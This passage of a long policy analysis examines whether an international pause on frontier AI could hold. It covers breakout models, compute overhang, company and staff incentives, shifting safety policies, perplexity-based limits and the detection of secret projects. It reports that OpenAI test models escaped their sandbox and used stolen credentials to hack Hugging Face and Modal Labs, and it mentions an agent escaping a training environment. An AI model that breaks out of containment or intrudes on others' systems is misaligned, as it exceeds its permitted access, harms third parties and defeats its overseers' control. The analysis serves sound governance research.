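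The window shrinks because compute grows, but the dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. He derives the payoffs from values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he says that no evidence guides those values. The cost of monitoring is also an assumption. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the 81% share for diffusion comes from fitting the model to them. Gan assumes a 12-month window for responding to a breach by the leader.

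He also assumes that a follower wins by overtaking the frozen leader, but in his own simulation overtaking is not enough to finish first. A follower that cheats from day one does overtake, but its research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same level, so the leader still reaches *F* = 1 first, in month 39.6, after the pause has ended. The model therefore describes a world where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because whoever holds it could disable the rival's programme.

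If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 40% in the game but 80% in the simulation. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, a race is so dangerous that a leader who discovered a breach would rather wait than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it from breaking the pause. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause can be sustained from then until month 10.4. Roussel and colleagues found something similar in their Subversion world, where the frontrunner is too afraid to race even when the laggard does.

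### Equal rivals

The United States and China may be more evenly matched than Gan's two countries. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No pause could be supported at Gan's baseline cost, but one could at least begin at half that cost.

If the two countries also have equal capability, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately. How long the pause is supportable then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes as much progress as a country makes in the first 12 months at full speed, the pause is supportable until month 12.4. If it takes nine months' worth, the pause is supportable until month 5.7, and if it takes six months' worth, the pause is never supportable.

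A country's prospects in an open race also matter. If the follower expected to end up with 45% of the control instead of half, it would gain less from the pause and be more tempted to cheat. The date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

Evenly matched countries have the most to gain from reassurance in Roussel and colleagues' model, but the least time to obtain it in Gan's. Together, these results suggest that a pause between such countries needs very good inspections from the first day.

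### The dry tinder objection

Plan A deliberately lets compute grow while holding back AI software. Tom Davidson objected to this in July 2026, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wooden buildings. The fire represents a software-driven intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI systems that do AI research might become far more capable through better software alone, on existing chips. More chips would speed this up.

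Davidson uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly a hundredfold in total. Growth slows after 2034, but compute still increases another hundredfold between 2033 and 2040. He also uses the group's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 (5 × 5) times as fast as without the deal, and in 2040 about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

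The factor of five is uncertain. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that his guess was about three. Gan's exponent of 0.5 implies 3.2. Because the factor applies four times over by 2040, small differences matter a great deal:

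| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Speed-up in 2033 | Speed-up in 2040 | Time for a year-long explosion in 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 81 | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
| 5 | 25 | 625 | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6 | 36 | 1,296 | 10 days | 7 hours |

The last column is hard to believe. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, so if an experiment takes a week, a developer has to wait a week however many chips it owns. Fitting a year of research into a day would mean avoiding almost every such delay at the first attempt. But the objection to Plan A doesn't depend on these extreme figures. Even the lowest estimate for 2033 leaves other governments only six weeks to notice a breach, agree on what it means and respond.

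Plan A also lets banned algorithms accumulate. Companies can develop new algorithms as long as they publish them, but an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A party that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. Meanwhile, more and more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and knowledge to set off their own intelligence explosion, so each party would have more rivals to worry about.

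Davidson expects the pause to become less stable, because a party that thinks a rival could reach superintelligence within a week is tempted to get there first. Davidson also expects that if the pause fails, the race that follows will be more dangerous than it would have been without a deal. How much that added danger matters depends on how dangerous AI would be anyway. For someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion would be 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one adds little risk. But someone who puts the risk at 10%, because a shortage of compute would probably prevent an explosion, should worry that Plan A removes the shortage.

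Kokotajlo accepts the problem. In the interview he imagined that a conflict over Taiwan would end the deal after a few years and the race would restart with ten or a hundred times the compute. Davidson doubts that governments would then carry out the plan's remedy, which is to destroy the new data centres.

Most of Plan A's overhang would build up before its complete halt, which runs from about 2035 to 2040. During the halt, compute would grow by about 60% a year, compared with 300% in Gan's model. If compute grew that slowly in Gan's main example, the response window would take roughly four to five and a half years, about the planned length of the halt, to shrink to 6.89 months. If the rivals were equal and a decisive lead were 12 months' progress, it would take only about two and a half years. The comparison is rough because Gan's pause begins at a lower level of capability than Plan A's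 halt.

Plan A would also make the rivals more equal. According to Davidson, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China at the start of the deal but less than twice as much by 2040, and Chinese companies would have access to all the published algorithms. He worries mainly that China might then win a renewed race. Gan's model suggests that a follower with more compute of its own leaves less time to respond, so the deal would become harder to keep even if the race never resumed.

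### Limiting chips or limiting software

If compute stopped growing, the response window in Gan's model would stop shrinking, however long the pause lasted. Davidson proposes something like this as an alternative to Plan A. The deal would ban new AI chips and chip factories but let developers raise capabilities slowly through better software. A party that broke it would have no large stock of new chips to draw on.

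A limit on chips might slow software too, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth of AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. But the model assumes software can't cause an intelligence explosion by itself, so we can't use it to judge whether a chip limit would prevent the one Davidson fears.

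Plan A limits software because a secret project can copy a published or stolen algorithm but can't copy a hundred thousand chips. If lawful progress comes mostly from compute, a secret project falls further behind. Plan A also argues that compute is the safer way to make AI more capable. A developer with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in readable text, whereas one that has to get more out of each chip may turn to "neuralese", reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read. Davidson agrees that this is a serious drawback of his alternative, though he thinks researchers will have to learn to align such systems eventually.

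A small secret cluster also matters more when lawful compute is scarce. Kokotajlo's example is a hidden project with 100,000 chips. Plan A's scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s in the world at the start of 2029, so the project would have one two-thousandth of the total. If the world's compute then grew another hundredfold, the project's share would be negligible. If governments instead scrapped all but a million chips, the hidden cluster would be a tenth the size of the lawful stock. Kokotajlo thinks such a project might give little strategic advantage under Plan A but a real one under a long halt with few lawful chips, especially if it improved its algorithms while negotiations over restarting continued.

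This is a good argument against shrinking the lawful stock drastically. It is weaker against freezing it, because a frozen stock of 200 million chips would still be two thousand times as large as the hidden cluster. A secret project that built a powerful AI would also have fewer resources to use in a world with few data centres and robots. Under Plan A, its AI could try to take over an enormous stock of chips and machines that other people had built.

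Davidson suggests ways to reduce leaks from his own proposal. Lawful projects could favour algorithms that work well only on a very large scale, or design software and chips together so that the software runs badly on anything else. They would also need better security. He is unsure which approach is safer overall, but favours starting with software because that is easier to reverse. If software proved more dangerous, governments could allow more chips. If they started with chips and found that they couldn't verify the deal, they would have to destroy hugely valuable data centres and factories, which few would want to do.

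This argument doesn't account for how hard it is to reverse progress in software. Governments can destroy a data centre, however reluctantly, but they can't make the researchers on a secret project forget an algorithm. A freeze on chips combined with tight limits on research, closer to MIRI's approach, would avoid both problems but would give up most of Plan A's promised benefits. The AI Futures Project says in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that a version of its plan that worked mainly by limiting compute would be easier to enforce, and that it would like someone to write that scenario.

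### Pausing now or at human-level AI

How quickly a party can break out also depends on how capable AI already is when the pause begins. In Gan's model, a country developing at full speed takes 18 months to get from *F* = 0 to *F* = 1, but it covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. A party that broke a pause at the halfway point would therefore be only three months from the top of the scale. Plan A puts its complete halt near the top, where AI matches the best human experts. Kokotajlo thinks going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take a few months or a year, without counting any extra compute.

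*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) gives several other reasons to stop early. AI that can do most jobs would be worth so much that companies would lobby hard against stopping. Such AI would also help people break the pause. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure and AI tends to improve most at tasks with measurable results. Forbidden research that now needs a team of experts might then need only one person in a garage with the latest model, which inspectors would find much harder to detect.

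Dickens also doubts that developers would stop when the time came. A company that plans to build up a lead and use it for last-minute safety work will have to choose between pausing, at a certain loss, and carrying on, at the risk of catastrophe. He expects the pressure to bias its judgement towards carrying on. Human-level AI might also change the economy and society so much that a plan made beforehand no longer works.

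People who would rather wait argue that AI is not catastrophically dangerous until it reaches human level, and that human-level AI could do much of the safety research. According to *Introducing Plan A*, researchers would not have to trust such AI completely, because they would keep it in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and people and other AI systems would monitor it. Alexander admits that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops short of building one.

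Starting a pause later also saves it for when it would be most useful. Alexander expects any pause to weaken with time, even if the parties stay on good terms. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project on hidden chips would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, inspectors could not find every violation. If a pause can last only a decade or two, Alexander would rather have human-level AI working on alignment during that time.

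Dickens accepts that the public already dislikes AI and would dislike it far more if it took people's jobs, which might create enough support for a pause to outweigh the money at stake. He hopes so, but doesn't think governments should count on it. He also concedes that AI may already have reached human level by the time governments are ready to act, in which case stopping as soon as possible would mean stopping at human level.

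Plan A also includes an early pause, so the two positions are closer than they look. In its scenario, the parties stop until they are confident that they can prevent the theft of model weights, and resume in January 2030. If they were not confident by then, they could stay paused. The remaining disagreement is over whether they should go on to human-level AI before they know how to control what comes after it. Governments that stop early can still decide to continue, but once they have built human-level AI, they can't easily get back the longer breakout time they had before.

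## Why companies, investors and staff might break a pause

A government that agrees to pause still has to make its own companies stop. Only a handful of firms could do the forbidden training, and the people who own, run and staff them have different incentives from a president. The owners would collect much of the profit if a breach succeeded, but everyone would share the harm if it went wrong. Each firm also has rivals at home that may be only weeks or months behind.

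### Revenue, investors and lobbying

A pause need not reduce a company's current sales, since even MIRI's draft treaty lets existing models stay in service. Investors would lose more, because they have paid for the growth they expect from better models. Suppose a company makes $10 billion a year in profit and its shares are worth $500 billion because investors expect profits to multiply. If an open-ended pause led them to value it like an ordinary business, at 20 times its profits, it would be worth $200 billion. The owners would lose $300 billion even if the company kept all its customers, and they could hope to recover most of it by getting the pause lifted.

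Investors would lose more from a pause the nearer they believe superintelligence is. One who expects it in 2050 might lose little from a five-year halt today, but one who expects it in 2028 may have bought AI shares mainly for that reason. Politicians would be affected too, because roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and a record third of American wealth depends on the same shares.

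Some investors would not want a breach. Someone who owns shares in all the leading AI companies gains little when one overtakes another, and has as much to lose from a catastrophe as anyone else. A founder whose fortune is in a single company has much more to gain if that company gets ahead.

A company that wanted to resume would probably lobby before it cheated, because lobbying is legal. It could ask for a higher ceiling, an exemption for defence work or a narrower definition of forbidden research. National security would be an obvious argument. Even OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay in favour of limits on superintelligence, says countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. That argument gets stronger as superintelligence approaches, particularly if the government already relies on the company's models for defence.

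### Stopping while a competitor continues

Companies can tolerate a short pause. Sam Altman said a security breach in July 2026 had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

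Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

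Losing six weeks matters little when progress takes years. But in Gan's model, the second half of the progress takes only three months, so six weeks would be half of that time. A company that expected such speed would be much more afraid of a rival that carried on, and would want stronger proof that the rival had stopped.

Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, but many insiders describe something closer to a trust game. If the insiders are right, a law that bound every domestic company equally could reassure each company about its domestic rivals, but not about foreign ones.

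### Staff who leave

Researchers can undermine a pause by taking their knowledge elsewhere. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an older forum post, argues that a pause would most hurt the employees who build frontier models, and that these employees often have high status and long experience in their company. They could threaten to leave together for a competitor, as OpenAI's staff did when its board fired Altman in 2023. A company that expects this has a reason never to pause, and one that pauses anyway may lose staff to a less careful rival and speed up its work.

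Pay adds to the problem because many staff own shares. In the example above, the pause cut the company's value by 60%, so a researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $3 million. Commenters on the post suggested paying staff mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, and buying back the shares they already own. The post recommends warning staff early, planning how to move them to other projects, and offering several years of paid leave to those who remain unhappy. One commenter proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if the company pauses.

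These measures would work best for a pause that covers every domestic company, since researchers would have to go abroad to continue the same work. They would be expensive for a company pausing alone. Another commenter noted that such a company would spend its savings to keep scarce people idle while its rivals trained new ones.

If AI systems come to do most AI research, companies will depend less on their staff. A company will lose less labour when a researcher leaves, but that researcher may still know a method that a rival with enough chips and automated researchers could use at once. A company would also need fewer people willing to help it break a pause.

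### What Anthropic promised and then dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic kept the commitment in its 2024 revision.

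Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company recommends strict measures for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason is that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

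Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons for the change. First, the capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest protections alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

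Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, a company that no longer expects to keep a promise does less harm by withdrawing it openly than by breaking it in secret. But this is also a clear case of the commitment problem, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to make the promised sacrifice. Its board approves changes to the policy, and the company only has to publish them by the day they take effect, whereas a state leaving MIRI's draft treaty would have to give a year's notice.

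Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| "Strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
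| "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In a close race, none of these clauses is likely to stop Anthropic. The first applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, and the second doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless or if Anthropic knows too little about one. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still had an appendix of competitor commitments.

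The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must remain more protective than the rival.

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code, and said it would expect to slow or pause if other developers verifiably did the same. This condition makes pausing a trust game between companies, and it leaves open who would verify that they had slowed or paused.

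### The Hugging Face breach and "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. It had made the unreleased model less likely to refuse requests. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their closed test environment and reach the internet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models had inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the solutions. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

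Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, as Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A company that doesn't know for days what its AI agents are doing could break a pause without its managers realising. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level in its safety policy, and several outside experts told Fortune that the model involved in the breach may have done so. By late July, OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the model but had not confirmed whether it had reached that level. OpenAI was itself deciding whether the condition for pausing its own development had been met.

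A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research might soon be automated and progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They also said that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

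The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, the congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), who also called for mandatory rules, reported more than 1,300 signatories by 4 August.

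About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the open letter, according to a rough count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter is weak evidence that staff would accept an actual pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that they "don't want a pause". Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he considers a planned approach better than a panicked one. An OpenAI employee who signed as viemccoy promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". Signatories like these might keep to a short pause and then press for its end.

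Critics raised three main objections, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. One came from the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signatories had asked for an international effort for this reason, but the US government can't guarantee that China would agree to one.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". They could, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since delayed work unilaterally. A long halt by one company would mostly let another take the lead, but each could still do more alone than it does now. Mowshowitz thinks moving more resources into safety would be in each company's own interest.

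The last objection is that leading companies want rules that keep newcomers out. The Next Web notes that this motive is alleged, not proven. Still, a pause keeps companies in their current order, which suits the leaders better than those trying to catch up. A company that expects to lose from a pause has more reason to lobby against it or cheat, much like the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model. Support also varied within companies. Meta's chief scientist signed the statement on the same day that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rivals for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

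### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit in November 2026, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest perplexity as the measure. As Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

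A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Log-perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a test text. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (David Manheim, 2026). He wants developers to stop at an agreed figure until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

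Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks. One is that perplexity misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports his comparison of four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal capability score:

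| Model | Pretraining result | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on perplexity would thus have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears such a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

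His remaining objection is that a company could easily make its model's perplexity worse without weakening the model. Suppose the lower limit is 0.70 and a company has trained a model that scores 0.65. If, on one token in every hundred, the model gave the right token about 1/150 of the probability it could, its score would rise by ln(150)/100, or about 0.05, and the model would appear to comply. The company could choose tokens that its customers rarely need.

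A company could also change how its model divides text into tokens. If the model's total loss on a passage is 650, its loss per token is 0.65 when the passage is split into 1,000 tokens but 0.72 when it is split into 900. Manheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. An inspector could remove this distortion by measuring loss per character.

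Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe an extreme way to evade a perplexity limit. A model that can never output the letter Z has infinite perplexity, yet it could be extremely capable. Inspectors would spot that trick, but Larsen and his co-authors think subtler ones may be hard even to define as cheating, because companies also change their training data, objectives and way of dividing text for ordinary reasons.

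A limit that companies can game encourages violations that look like compliance. Someone who accuses a company of breaking the limit has to show why it made a technical choice, and the company will usually have an innocent explanation. Its competitors may suspect the truth but have no clear breach to point to, so they are likely to protect themselves by gaming the limit too. Every company could then keep racing while reporting compliance.

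Larsen and his co-authors would have auditors read the training code and data, and try to draw out any abilities that a company had hidden. They also worry that, even if companies comply honestly, unused training methods could build up into an overhang. Reinforcement learning on existing models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could improve a flawed standard over time.

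Kaplan would add other measures, including a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Another option is to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, but companies would then be tempted to relabel that work as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore rather have a definition that wrongly counts some harmless work than one that misses dangerous work. A rule that counted everything an AI company does would be the hardest to game, but it would also restrict the safety research that a pause is meant to allow.

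Auditors are also limited in what they can reveal. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but rivals had to take them largely on trust. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Competitors might believe several independent auditors more readily than one.

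### What could bind a company

In a September 2026 letter, the main legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to create a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once (New York State Assembly, 2026). A voluntary agreement would be quick to set up, but any company could leave it as easily as Anthropic changed its policy. It might also be illegal, since competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this problem when he signed "Pacing the Frontier".

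Existing laws don't require a pause. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A company can comply with these laws even if its framework doesn't promise to pause. The fines are also small. The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. A law meant to enforce a pause would need much larger fines, or criminal charges against the managers responsible.

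Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, works better for accidents like the Hugging Face breach than for catastrophes. If a company worth $1 trillion took a 5% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $5 trillion. The company could lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss would be only $50 billion. If superintelligence killed everyone, the company would pay nothing, because there would be no courts to enforce liability.

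A licensing requirement could stop a company before it did any harm. Amodei has suggested an agency like the US aviation regulator that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a body that reviews models before launch. For a pause, the government would have to require companies to get permission earlier, before a large training run. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would require this permission.

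The US government has already shown that it can act quickly against a company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied, and access returned on 1 July. Nolan reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought the model had similar capabilities. In October, Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

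So a state can take a leading company's best products off the market, even without a law written for the purpose. But a pause on training might be harder to enforce, for two reasons. Customers notice immediately when a model disappears, whereas a company could continue a training run inside its own data centre without anyone outside knowing. The government also wanted the company to stop in this case. Officials who wanted their country to win the race could instead lift the export controls and quietly let a favoured company continue.

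Controls on what companies sell would also miss some of the danger. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

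## Whether a secret project would be found in time

A government that broke a pause in secret would help its companies hide the work. The other parties would have to find the project themselves before it produced anything decisive.

### Staying hidden and moving fast

A secret project succeeds only if it stays hidden and finishes in time. Suppose a government thinks its project has a 40% chance of staying hidden and, if it does, a 20% chance of finishing in time. The chance of success is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. Better inspections could halve that by halving the chance of staying hidden, and tighter chip controls could do the same by slowing the project.

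A slow project is more likely to be found because it has to stay hidden for longer. If inspectors have a 15% chance of finding a project in any given year, a project that needs 12 years has a 14% chance (0.85¹²) of escaping them, while one that needs three years has a 61% chance. Even modest inspections would therefore catch most slow projects. The monitoring that Gan's model requires on the first day of a pause catches only about a third of breaches within a year, but it would catch 99% of projects that took 12 years.

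Deterrence depends on what the cheating government believes about these chances, even if it is wrong. The officials who would run a secret project want the money for it, so they may tell their leader that it is safer and faster than it is. If the real chance of success is 3% and the leader thinks it is 30%, the inspectors will probably catch the project but won't have prevented it. To protect their sources, intelligence agencies usually hide how much they can see, which weakens deterrence because a rival can't be deterred by a capability it doesn't know about.

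### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project estimates that, under Plan A, a secret Chinese project could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal starts (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. The median is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before accounting for the chance that inspectors find the project. The secret project in the scenario has only about 500,000, while the world has about 200 million, roughly half of which are used for AI research.

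Readers of the scenario asked why such a project would need more than ten years when an open race would have reached superintelligence in about one. The group answers that the project would have very little compute. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose that one year of research on 100 million chips would have been enough. The table shows how long a project with fewer chips would need, first if ten times the compute makes research 3.2 times as fast, as in Gan's model, and then if it makes research five times as fast, the figure Davidson used.

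| Hidden H100 equivalents | Share of 200 million | Years needed (3.2 times) | Years needed (5 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 22 | 77 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 | 41 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8 | 19 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 6 | 12 |

The calculation assumes that the project gets no more chips and no outside help. Under Plan A, it could read other developers' published methods, so it would probably be faster than calculated. The range from six to 77 years shows how uncertain a secret project's speed is, even to someone who knows how many chips it has.

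The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project would both stay hidden and move fast enough, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. Whether 10% is low enough to deter a government depends on how much the government could gain and how much it trusts its rival. In the earlier breakout example, a 6% chance of success would deter a government that fully trusted its rival, but not one that saw a 10% chance each year of the rival breaking out first.

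Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people who fear secret projects should fear an open race even more. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the main AI companies could presumably do it in a few months with their far larger data centres. This is a good argument for signing a deal, but it is less reassuring once a complete halt is in force, because only the hidden project is still running.

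### Doubts about the estimates

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China could benefit from signing the deal and running a secret project even if the project failed. But the deal would slow America whether or not China cheated. A government that valued this highly would have more to lose if inspectors found the project and the Americans started racing again. The objection is stronger if being caught would do China little harm, which depends on how the other parties would respond.

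Superintelligence also may not need so much compute. A common estimate is that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as one H100. If that is right, someone who discovered how might be able to run over a million minds as capable as a person's on 1.5 million H100s. A project that found a method anywhere near as efficient as the brain would need less time than the table gives.

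*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had come up with around half of them using less than eight H100 equivalents. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations have different effects at different scales. A secret project could therefore generate promising ideas with little compute but might struggle to tell which would work at large scale.

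Officials may also explain the evidence away. The range of 0.1% to 1.4% is what China could hold without giving the Americans *unambiguous* evidence, so the Americans might still have plenty of ambiguous evidence. An official would have to decide whether a gap in the chip records was a clerical error or a secret project. An official who had negotiated the deal, or who expected the stock market to crash without it, would have a reason to call it a clerical error.

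Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is cheating, and that a certain kind of warning appears in 60% of years when it cheats and 10% of years when it doesn't. After one warning, the chance that the rival is cheating is only 24%. A second, equally reliable warning from an unrelated source would raise it to 65%. Officials are often right to dismiss a single warning, so a pause needs several independent ways to detect cheating.

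### What chip smuggling reveals

The best real-world evidence on hidden chips comes from American export controls, which have banned the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

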